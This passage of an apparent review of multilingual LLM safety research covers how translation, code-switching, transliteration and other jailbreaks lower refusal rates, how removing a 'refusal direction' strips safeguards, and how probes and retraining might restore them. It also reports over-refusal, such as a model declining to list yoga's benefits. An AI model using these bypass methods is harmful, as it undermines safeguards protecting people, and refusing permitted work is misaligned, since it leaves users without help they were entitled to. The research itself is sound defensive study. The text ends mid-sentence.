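*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports both kinds of measure for two small open models, tested in English and 11 other languages. One model's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94% in English to 74% in Turkish, while its StrongREJECT score, which measures how useful the harmful answers are (here out of 100), rose from 1.5 to 8.0. A 20-point drop in refusals with only a 6.5-point rise in that score suggests that the model gave poor answers to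 many of the requests it stopped refusing. However, the two measures used different sets of requests, so the changes may not concern similar answers.

The other model refused unsafe requests about as often in every language, but its false refusals rose from 6.4% of safe prompts in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A single safety score would not have shown this increase, and an attack success rate does not count false refusals.

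### Separating the model, the request and the language

Even with a good judge, one unsafe answer in Swahili has several possible causes. The model may be weak at refusing in every language or only in Swahili, the request may be hard to refuse in any language, or this particular request may get past refusals only in Swahili. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. They treated language models as the students and safe answers as correct.

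The researchers gave the 315 MultiJail requests, in ten languages, to 16 models from five companies. They tested each model at up to four settings for how randomly it picks its words, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored the responses from 5 (a clear refusal) to 1 (full step-by-step help). The researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe and treated the 0.7% that were invalid or missing as gaps in the data. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 responses as safe or unsafe, and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of them.

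The probability of a safe response from model j to request i in language L is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | how safe the model is in general |
| δ | how much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
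| β | how hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | how much harder the language makes requests in general |
| τ | how much harder this request is in this language than the other terms predict |
| α | how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition, so English is the baseline for everything else.

With invented values of α = 1, θ = 2, δ = 0 and β = 0, the bracket equals 2 in English and the probability of a safe response is σ(2) ≈ 0.88. If the same model receives the same request in a language with γ = 0.3, where this request also has τ = 1.0, the bracket falls to 2 − 1.3 = 0.7 and the probability to 0.67, so unsafe responses rise from about 12% to 33%. The language term alone would have raised them only to about 15%, so most of the increase comes from τ, the term specific to this request in this language.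 If the model were also weak in that language, with δ = −0.5, the probability of a safe response would fall to 0.55.

A penalty of 1.3 gives the same prediction whichever terms it comes from, so a single response isn't enough to identify what went wrong. The researchers had to fix the scale by choosing 40 requests that seemed to behave alike in every language and holding their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ are small.

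The researchers tested the choice of those 40 anchors on simulated data. When half of the simulated requests behaved differently across languages, all in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable, worse than choosing at random. With a mixture resembling the real data, 27% were unsuitable. But that mixture came from the real data, so this result only shows that the method is consistent with itself. The individual values of τ are the least certain part of the results. When the researchers used another language instead of English as the baseline, two lists of the hundred largest gaps shared about 55 entries on average. The ranking of models by θ changed much less.

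Even so, τ improves the predictions. The researchers hid some of the data and measured how well the model distinguished safe responses from unsafe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The full model scored 0.940, and the version without τ scored 0.888. The full model scored 0.875 on a language absent from the data used to fit it. For a company absent from that data, a simple table of the average result for each request in each language scored 0.863 and the full model scored 0.834, so the extra terms help less with unfamiliar models.

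The largest gaps were more common in Javanese and Swahili than in other languages, and more common for theft and weapons than for discrimination. Responses in low-resource languages also varied more between tries. The number of tries therefore matters more in those languages, because an attacker gains most from repeating a request when the model refuses it only some of the time.

### Models that were least safe in English

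Deng and colleagues and Yong and colleagues both found English to be one of the safest languages for GPT-4. In this larger test, English was the least safe language overall, and 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe responses most often in English.

These 22 findings are not independent. Sixteen come from variants of xAI's Grok (two versions, each with and without reasoning, in four settings), four from one DeepSeek model in four settings, and two from Anthropic's Claude family. Changing the setting hardly changes a model's estimated safety. Two settings of one model differed in θ by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.47 for different models with similar unsafe rates. When Zhang and colleagues counted each model once, English was the least safe language for six of 16, and four of those six must be Grok variants. Grok also strongly affects the overall result for English, because it supplies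 a quarter of the configurations and has the highest unsafe rates.

Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of requests in English but 12.3% in Bengali. Without reasoning, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's overall rate was about 3%, so any difference between languages is small.

Grok might have looked safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the requests, which was often the case for the small open models in the study by Nawal and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1 mini, to find replies in which Grok had not understood the language. It flagged 2.2% of Grok's replies in the three low-resource languages, with the highest rate, 4%, in Javanese. Leaving out the flagged replies raised the unsafe rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still about six points below English.

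That check was fairly lenient, because it counted any engagement with the content as understanding. A model that half understood a request and gave a vague answer would pass, and its answer would be scored as safe if it contained only general information. The researchers' own reading of 300 prompt-response pairs is better evidence. Where English was the least safe language, they found detailed help in English and a short refusal in the low-resource language, so for these models the low-resource refusals seem to be real.

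Mismatched generalization doesn't predict this result, because refusal examples should be most plentiful in English. Zhang and colleagues propose no mechanism. They considered whether prompts originally written in English work better in English, but think this unlikely, partly because 22 of 53 configurations showed the same reversal on XSafety, a separate set of requests. Eight GPT configurations showed the reversal only on XSafety, and eight Grok configurations showed it only on the first set. Reversals evidently aren't limited to one test or one company, but which models show them depends on the requests.

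### How much bad translation matters

Marx and Dunaiski blamed poor machine translation for the lower success rates in Xhosa and Zulu. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

Marx and Dunaiski found that better translations make attacks more successful, but in the MultiJail data, better translations went with slightly safer responses. The correlations were between 0.11 and 0.21 on two automated measures of translation quality and only 0.05 on native speakers' ratings.

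A bad translation can raise or lower a jailbreak's success rate. It may weaken the word that would have triggered a refusal, so that the model answers, or it may garble the request until no useful answer is possible. The first is more likely in a short request with one wrong word, and the second in a long conversation where errors build up. The two effects partly cancel when success rates are averaged.

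MultiJail also contained few bad translations. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found only 40 (4%) poor or unintelligible. Bad translation can therefore explain little of the overall variation, even if it badly distorts the results in those cases. The average τ was 0.58 for the poor translations and 0.13 for the good ones. In the worked example, adding this difference, about 0.46, to the difficulty would raise unsafe responses from 12% to 18%.

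The researchers identified six serious mistranslations among the most extreme gaps, where two would be expected by chance. In one, a request about car theft had become a Bengali question about warming up a car, and 57% of the responses counted as unsafe. Answering the Bengali question would hardly be a jailbreak, so some of these apparent safety failures may be faults in the dataset. But mistranslation can't be the only cause even for this request, because it had one of the 15 largest gaps in seven of the nine languages. Part of the gap may come from how reliably models refuse the English wording.

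Native speakers reviewed 30 perfect translations with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American social security numbers. Some prompts also seemed less threatening in the other language, even though every word was translated correctly. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are.

Marx and Dunaiski discarded many conversations whose machine translation fell below a strict quality threshold, so even their fixed scripts came from the better translations. Their human testers changed the conversation as well as the wording, so the study can't separate the effects of good translation and good persuasion. Separating them would require sending the same fixed conversations in both a machine translation and a fluent speaker's translation.

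The English version of MultiJail is also flawed. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of its 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless on their face, including one from a user who wants to stop criminals from using their credit card. A model that refuses this request is scored as safe, even though it has only failed to help the user.

### Rankings that change with the comparison

Another way to isolate the effect of translation is to start only from requests that a model handled safely in English. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, did this for ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages, measuring

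$$\text{bypass rate} = P(\text{unsafe in language } L \mid \text{safe in English})$$

The average rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The study comes from industry, as Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data (2026). In conference material, the company had described weaker protection outside English as a liability for AI developers.

The bypass rate leaves out requests that already drew unsafe answers in English, so those failures aren't attributed to translation. But it counts only changes from safe to unsafe. If translation makes ten safe answers unsafe and twenty unsafe answers safe, the bypass rate counts only the ten. Grok could therefore have a substantial bypass rate in Bengali while being safer in Bengali than in English. Chance also adds to the rate, because a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time in the same language. A second round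 of English answers would show how much of the rate is due to chance.

Migone also found that the rates do not give a stable ranking of models. Nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of applying the English condition, although the responses stayed the same and all three methods estimate the same quantity.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Two tomato models each get 100 questions three times in English and once in Welsh. Model A declines 60 questions all three times in English and another 30 twice. In Welsh, it answers 12 of the 60 and 24 of the 30. Model B declines 90 questions all three times in English and answers 27 of them in Welsh. If only questions declined all three times count as safe in English, the bypass rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%, for A and 27 out of 90, or 30%, for B. If two refusals out of three are enough, A's rate rises to 36 out of 90, or 40%,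 while B's stays at 30%, so B ranks as the safer model instead of A.

The pattern across languages is somewhat better supported. Risk was concentrated in certain language families, which were much the same for every model. Migone warns that the models may share this pattern because the translations into some languages failed. Differences between models remained after every control, and translation is a less likely explanation for them if all ten models received the same text.

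Zhang and colleagues found similar instability. When they ranked models by θ instead of by the raw rate of unsafe responses, 43% of the configurations moved by at least ten places. The rates also changed with the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as judge, GPT-4o mini's unsafe rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, and the least safe Grok configuration's rose from 28.8% to 32.7%. The three models in that comparison stayed in the same order, so large differences between models are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

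Averages over languages can also make a gap look smaller than it is. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores on 670 English prompts with scores on the full four-language set, which includes those prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 on the full set. Since English makes up a quarter of that set, the average for the other three languages must be about 0.49, a drop of about 0.16 rather than 0.12. Three other models scored slightly higher on the full set than in English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, the maximum, on both, so harder requests would be needed to test whether they are weaker in some languages than in others.

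## Measurements inside the model

Better scoring makes success rates easier to trust, but a harmful answer looks the same whether the model missed the harm in the request or detected it and answered anyway. With open-weight models, researchers can look for the difference in the numbers the model computes before it starts its reply.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer receives a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The layer adds to these numbers and passes them on. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space can correspond to a property of the text, such as its language or topic, so that points further along the direction represent text with more of that property.

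A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. To build one for the tomato model, a researcher would record the model's activations for questions about tomatoes and for other questions, then find the direction that best separates the two groups. A common measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random tomato question higher than a random question about something else. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

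A high AUC shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. A probe could probably detect whether a question ends with a question mark, but that doesn't affect whether the tomato model declines it. A probe can also succeed by detecting a different property, such as length if the tomato questions in the sample are shorter than the others.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they keep the prompt the same and, while the model runs, either add a direction to the activations or remove their component along it. If the model then refuses more or fewer questions, the direction affects refusal. Removal is usually the better test of what the model normally relies on, because adding a direction can produce activations that no real prompt would.

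### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied both kinds of steering to 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. They computed the direction as a difference of means:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

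Here h(x) is the model's activation for prompt x at one layer and one token, and each set D contained 128 prompts. The researchers calculated r at every layer for each marker after the user's message. They kept the version that changed refusals most and other behaviour least.

Without steering, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed at every layer, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

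Other results suggest that this direction is not the whole mechanism. When Arditi and colleagues permanently removed it from the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its usual one. The model apparently had a way of refusing that did not depend on the direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of tasks that the model cannot do, and finds a different direction for each. Steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing both refusals and false refusals, but removing directions left other components of refusal in place.

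The formula also does not establish what r represents. The models refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones, so r could represent the harm in a request, the model's refusal of it, or a mixture of the two.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless questions that it refused, such as one about how to "strangle" financial options. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

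The researchers measured activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last marker after it. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that a model answered resembled those for harmful requests it refused. By the last marker, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. Harmless questions that a model wrongly refused showed the opposite change. The models therefore seem to represent harm by the end of the instruction and determine whether to refuse at the markers. Consistent with this, removing the markers cut Llama 3's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

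To summarise the harm signal for one prompt, Zhao and colleagues used the score

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big[\cos(h^{l},\mu^{l}_{\text{harmful}})-\cos(h^{l},\mu^{l}_{\text{harmless}})\big]$$

where L is the number of layers, each μ is the average activation for a group of prompts, and the cosine measures how closely two directions agree. A positive score means that the prompt looks more like the harmful group. A similar score at the last marker measures refusal.

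Scores like these only show what is present in the models, so the researchers also steered them. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because a model that sees more harm in a request should now answer "Certainly". Adding the harm direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", and subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly". The refusal direction thus seems to push the model towards negative replies whatever the question, while the harm direction changes the model's judgement of the request.

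The harm signal does not always lead to refusal. Steering along the harm direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, but the other two models refused far fewer.

### What a jailbreak changes

Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals for three kinds of jailbreak: strings of characters found by computer search, fixed templates into which an attacker inserts a request, and persuasion, which rewords the request to talk the model into helping. Strings and templates generally weakened the refusal signal, often while the harm signal stayed high. Persuasion sometimes turned the harm signal negative as well.

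The harm score can also serve as a detector, with zero as the cut-off. These are the percentages of successful jailbreak prompts that it still classed as harmful:

| Model | Search strings | Templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 53.5 | 75.0 |

Between a quarter and almost three fifths of the successful persuasion prompts hid the harm, so even this kind of jailbreak often worked while the harm remained detectable. On Qwen2, templates hid the harm more often than persuasion did. The way an attacker disguises a request therefore only roughly predicts what happens inside the model.

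The detector classed as harmless between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless questions that the models had refused, so it was not flagging everything as harmful. However, the cut-off of zero is a convenient choice, and the researchers acknowledge that the right value may differ.

They also retrained models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harm score for those requests hardly changed. GPT-4's outputs showed a similar gap between detecting harm and refusing when it flagged disguised prompts that models had answered.

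### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the tomato model has only two activations per question, and that the average is (4, 3) for English questions about tomatoes and (0, 0) for other English questions. The difference of means is r = (4, 3), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives (0.8, 0.6), so the score for a question with activations (a, b) is

$$s = 0.8a + 0.6b$$

If the model declines when the score is above 3, it treats these questions as follows (all the numbers are invented):

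| Question | Activations | Score | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, tomatoes | (4, 3) | 5.0 | declines |
| English, other | (0, 0) | 0.0 | answers |
| Welsh, tomatoes | (1, 2) | 2.0 | answers |
| Welsh, other | (0, −1) | −0.6 | answers |
| Language it cannot read, tomatoes | (−1, 0) | −0.8 | answers or writes nonsense |
| Language it cannot read, other | (−1, 0) | −0.8 | answers or writes nonsense |

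In Welsh, a probe can easily separate the tomato question from the other one, since 2.0 is well above −0.6. The model still answers the tomato question because 2.0 is below the threshold. Moving both Welsh questions 1.5 units along the refusal direction would raise their scores to 3.5 and 0.9, and the model would then decline only the tomato question. In the language the model cannot read, both questions have the same activations, so any change that made it decline one would make it decline the other.

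A developer could fix the Welsh failure by changing the threshold or the score, but fixing the other one requires teaching the model more of the language.

### Refusal directions in other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the English refusal direction from models in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, then tested them with prompts in 14 languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose greatly in every language, which would be unlikely if the models had learned refusal separately in each one. Removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in most cases. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel. By "safety-aligned" the researchers mean languages in which a model reliably refuses plain harmful requests.

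Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Models refuse less in some languages even though the refusal mechanism is shared across languages. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for two tight, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

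However, the score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, even though the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. So poor separation can't be the whole explanation. The position of the two groups relative to the threshold also matters, as in the Welsh example.

Ivanova, in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. These are the rates of compliance with harmful requests after removing each language's direction, in per cent:

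| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The high figures for Bashkir and Tajik requests are misleading, because the model complied with most of them before any steering. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

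$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

where c is the compliance rate as a fraction. For the Belarusian direction on Bashkir requests, this is (0.895 − 0.879)/(1 − 0.879), or about 0.13. For the Tajik direction on Tajik requests it is zero, and for the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests it is −1.30, which means that removal made the model refuse more.

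Ivanova concludes that transfer is graded. It works well from languages in which the model usually refuses and fails from those in which it seldom does. This makes sense for Bashkir, where there is little refusal for a direction to capture. But "fails" is too strong for Tajik. By the same formula, removing the Tajik direction produced 63% of the possible change in Belarusian and 30% in English. Removing a random direction for comparison would help show how much of this effect is specific to refusal.

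Steering in the other direction was only partly effective. Adding the English direction cut compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to about 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, compliance fell only to 41% and 43%. The study covers one model, and no native speaker of the three new languages checked the translations.

### Eighteen languages and four alterations

Minionese, the benchmark by Ifebi and colleagues, compares translation with other ways of changing a request's language. It has 385 harmful requests, each with a harmless partner that replaces the harmful words and keeps the same structure and length. The 18 languages fall into four tiers by the amount of training data available:

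| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese |

The researchers altered every pair in four ways, which gave 385 × 2 × 18 × 4 = 55,440 prompts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

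| Alteration | What changes | Examples of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The whole request | Llama: about 8% in tier 1, over 70% in tiers 3 and 4 |
| Translationese | The request goes into the language, back to English and into the language again | Llama in Hindi: 48%, against 15% for translation |
| Code-switching | Only the words that make the request harmful | Llama: 82% in Yoruba, 85% in Zulu |
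| Transliteration | The translated request goes into a different script | Llama: 99% in Korean, 97% in Chinese |

The biggest change came between tiers 2 and 3. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and alteration in tier 2, but in 31% of those in tier 3. Qwen's figure fell from 88% to 50%, and Aya's from 75% to 31%. In tier 4, translated requests succeeded on average about 80% of the time on Llama, 55% on Qwen and 35% on Aya. The Aya results are hard to interpret because the paper also reports that Aya complied in 95% of tier 4 combinations.

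In all these rates, any reply except a refusal counts as a success, the same rule that produced such high figures in Yoruba and Hmong. This matters most for transliteration, because Chinese in Latin letters without tone marks is highly ambiguous. Some of Llama's 97% may be answers to a different question from the one in the prompt.

The low rates are also suspect. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use Latin letters, so converting them to the Latin alphabet should remove little more than accents and other marks. Yet attacks on Qwen succeeded 75% and 90% of the time with the ordinary translations and never with the converted ones. Ifebi and colleagues take this as evidence that the script determines how vulnerable a model is, but a fault in the conversion could also explain the zeros.

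### Harm below the threshold and harm not represented

Ifebi and colleagues then looked inside the models for two kinds of failure. In the first, which they call subthreshold activation, the harm signal is present but the activations do not reach far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal, as with the Welsh question. In the second, the harm signal collapses, as with the language that the tomato model cannot read.

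Their probes gave an AUC of at least 0.85 for tiers 1 to 3, yet the models complied with many tier 3 requests, which fits the first failure. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell almost to chance in the later layers, which fits the second. The angle between each language's harm directions and the English ones increased with tier, from 40–65 degrees in tier 1 to 85–90 degrees in tier 4. (In the worked example, the Welsh and English differences are about 35 degrees apart.) Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so the tier 4 angles suggest that those harm directions have almost no connection with the English ones.

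When the researchers classified each language layer by layer, most cases were mixed, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weakened. A few tier 4 cases lost only the harm signal. No case had a strong harm signal but no refusal signal.

None of this involved steering, and Ifebi and colleagues say their explanation of the behaviour is still correlational. The main probe results also come from translated requests. The paper proposes that transliteration destroys the harm signal and that code-switching disrupts how a model identifies the language, but the second idea in particular still needs a direct test.

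Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, did use steering on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, where they refused only 9.8% of harmless requests. A harm direction computed from ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of them and well above chance in all, including Yoruba. The scores of harmful prompts had shifted downwards, as in the Welsh example.

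Adding the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it. This alone is weak evidence, because adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless questions, such as one about yoga. A better test is whether the model's activations contain enough information to determine which prompts should receive the direction. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. They added the direction when the classifier flagged a prompt and removed it otherwise. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

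The two studies disagree about Yoruba, perhaps because they chose their harmless prompts differently. In Minionese, each harmless prompt differs from its harmful partner by only a few words. Aziz and colleagues used an extended version of the collection by Wang and colleagues, whose harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets, so their classifiers might partly detect differences in style or topic. Style can't explain everything, though, because the classifiers also worked on other sets of requests, with a balanced accuracy on MultiJail of up to 93% for Gemma but 77% for Llama.

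In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so most of its refusals had little to do with harm. For about two thirds of the harmful requests that Qwen still answered after steering, the classifier had flagged the request and the researchers had added the direction, so a better threshold would not fix these failures. On Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had missed.

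### Literal and culturally adapted requests

Translated English requests may not resemble what people would write in their own language. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared two versions of harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected a literal machine translation, then rewrote it to suit local culture and usage. The researchers measured how much of the English refusal direction survived in each version:

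$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{English}}\cdot r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{English}}\cdot r_{\text{English}}}\times 100$$

Each r is the difference between the means for unsafe and safe prompts in one language. For the tomato model, the Welsh difference is (1, 3), so the retained part is 13/25, or 52%. In the versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 that the researchers tested, the retained part was below 10% for every language except Swahili on Llama, where it was about 27% for literal questions and 28% for adapted ones. Several values were negative.

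Cultural adaptation made much less difference than language. Within each language, the literal and adapted directions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95. The adapted Hausa version retained slightly less of the English signal than the literal version, which itself retained less than 1%.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the concepts without connecting them to refusal, but they say that their evidence is correlational and that only interventions could confirm this missing connection. The models also split Amharic words into many small tokens, which may distort the activations before any refusal mechanism acts.

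Their results seem to conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues, who found usable harm signals in Amharic and Swahili. A small retained part can be consistent with that finding, because two groups with similar average scores can still be easy to separate if scores vary little within each group. A negative value is harder to reconcile because it means harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. The studies used different prompts and layers, and Aziz and colleagues averaged their direction over ten languages. Any of these differences could contribute to the apparent conflict.

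Oppong and colleagues checked behaviour by calculating the probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase. This probability averaged 1.05% for literal questions and 1.15% for adapted ones. The measure probably misses many refusals that are phrased differently, since Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili requests.

### Which attacks fit which failure

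Search strings are the clearest case of a model recognising a harmful request and answering it anyway. Templates are another case on the two Llama models, and translation into languages such as Hindi and Turkish probably is too, because probes still detect the harm. "Recognising" here means only that the activations contain information about the harm. Steering shows that models can use that kind of signal, but nobody has shown that they used it for each jailbroken prompt.

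Persuasion fits the explanation that the model fails to recognise harm in a substantial minority of cases on two models and in a majority on Llama 2. Romanised text probably fits this explanation too when the model can't work out the words. The evidence is divided for the least-resourced languages, and both failures may occur in the same language.

None of these experiments measures harm and refusal signals for unfinished code, stories or past-tense questions. For those attacks, the best evidence is still what models write when asked about the harm or when reasoning aloud.

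A model might be protected even when it doesn't recognise a request as harmful. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes reducing harmful answers by pruning, which means removing some of a model's weights. When the researchers translated requests into nine languages, pruning made the answers less harmful in every model and language tested, though harmfulness was already fairly low before pruning.

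Most of the evidence on harm signals comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the experiments on models with up to 72 billion parameters tested refusal in English. Larger commercial models, which Marx and Dunaiski found hard to jailbreak by translation alone, may fail differently. Outside researchers cannot run these probes on models whose weights are private, so only the companies can check whether a model that complies with a harmful request in Zulu still represents it internally as harmful.

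## Retraining experiments

Probes can show that a model represents the harm in a request, but not what it would take to make the model refuse. Retraining tests this more directly. If the tomato model answers in Welsh only because its refusal examples were in English, training it on Welsh refusals should make it refuse in Welsh too. If it still answers, it may know too little Welsh to learn from them, or the pressure to answer may be too strong.

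Retraining may teach a model to refuse only requests that resemble the new examples, so the most informative tests use forms or languages left out of the training. Earlier tests gave mixed results. Ding and colleagues found that refusals learned on code carried over to tables but hardly to stories. Training on past-tense requests taught models to refuse new past-tense requests, but also made them refuse more harmless ones. Training a model to switch to a refusal partway through an answer gave some protection against other attacks.

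### Standard safety training in ten languages

*The Language Barrier* started with the base version of Llama 2 7B and a public collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. It used machine translation to put the collection into five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian). It trained one model to imitate good replies and another with rewards as well, then compared both with Meta's chat version of Llama 2.

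GPT-4 sorted the replies to harmful requests into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant text. In this table, the harmful rate is a share of the relevant replies only, and all figures are in per cent:

| Model | Harmful: high-resource | Harmful: low-resource | Relevant: high-resource | Relevant: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Trained on examples | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
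| Also trained with rewards | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat model | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Before safety training, the high-resource and low-resource languages were only three points apart. Afterwards the gap was between 12 and 21 points, so most of it came from safety training working better in some languages than in others. A lack of training examples in some languages can't be the whole reason, because the two models the researchers trained had examples in all ten. Training on a single low-resource language helped neither group, and training on a single high-resource language helped only the high-resource group.

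The researchers infer that the bottleneck is pretraining, because the model saw too little text in these languages. About three quarters of the base model's replies in low-resource languages were unrelated to the request, which supports this explanation. But the researchers did not test it directly by varying the pretraining data. Their machine translations may also have been worse in Kamba than in Spanish, which would have made the Kamba safety examples less useful.

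Deng and colleagues got better results by retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on automatically generated examples in ten languages, which substantially reduced its unsafe replies to plain requests. Perhaps refusal examples in a language help only once a model understands that language well enough. This is a guess, because the two studies differ in model, languages and training data, but later work gives it some support.

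### Three newer methods

Three methods from 2026 try to extend the refusals a model already has, so that developers don't have to write examples for every language and form of request. Qin, Wang and colleagues, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, train a model to behave in weaker languages as it does when it can also read the request in English. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *LASA*, detect harm at a layer that represents meaning more than language, and train the model to use the result. *HARC* trains a model so that its harm and refusal signals rise together.

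| | Self-distillation | LASA | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training data | Harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali | Requests and rated replies in English, Chinese and Korean | Harmful requests paired with refusals |
| Left out of training | Six languages | Seven languages, and requests in emoji | Four kinds of jailbreak |
| Attacks adapted to the method | None in the main tests | None in the main tests | Not tested |

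In an adapted attack, the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get around it. Without tests against such attacks, the results below show only how the methods handle existing requests and jailbreaks.

### Learning from the model's own English

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In self-distillation both are copies of the same model, but the teacher gets more information. If the tomato model were trained this way, the student would get only the Welsh question, while the teacher would also get its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Welsh. The student would learn to produce what the teacher would have written, so nobody would have to supply a Welsh refusal.

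For a reply y of n tokens, training minimises

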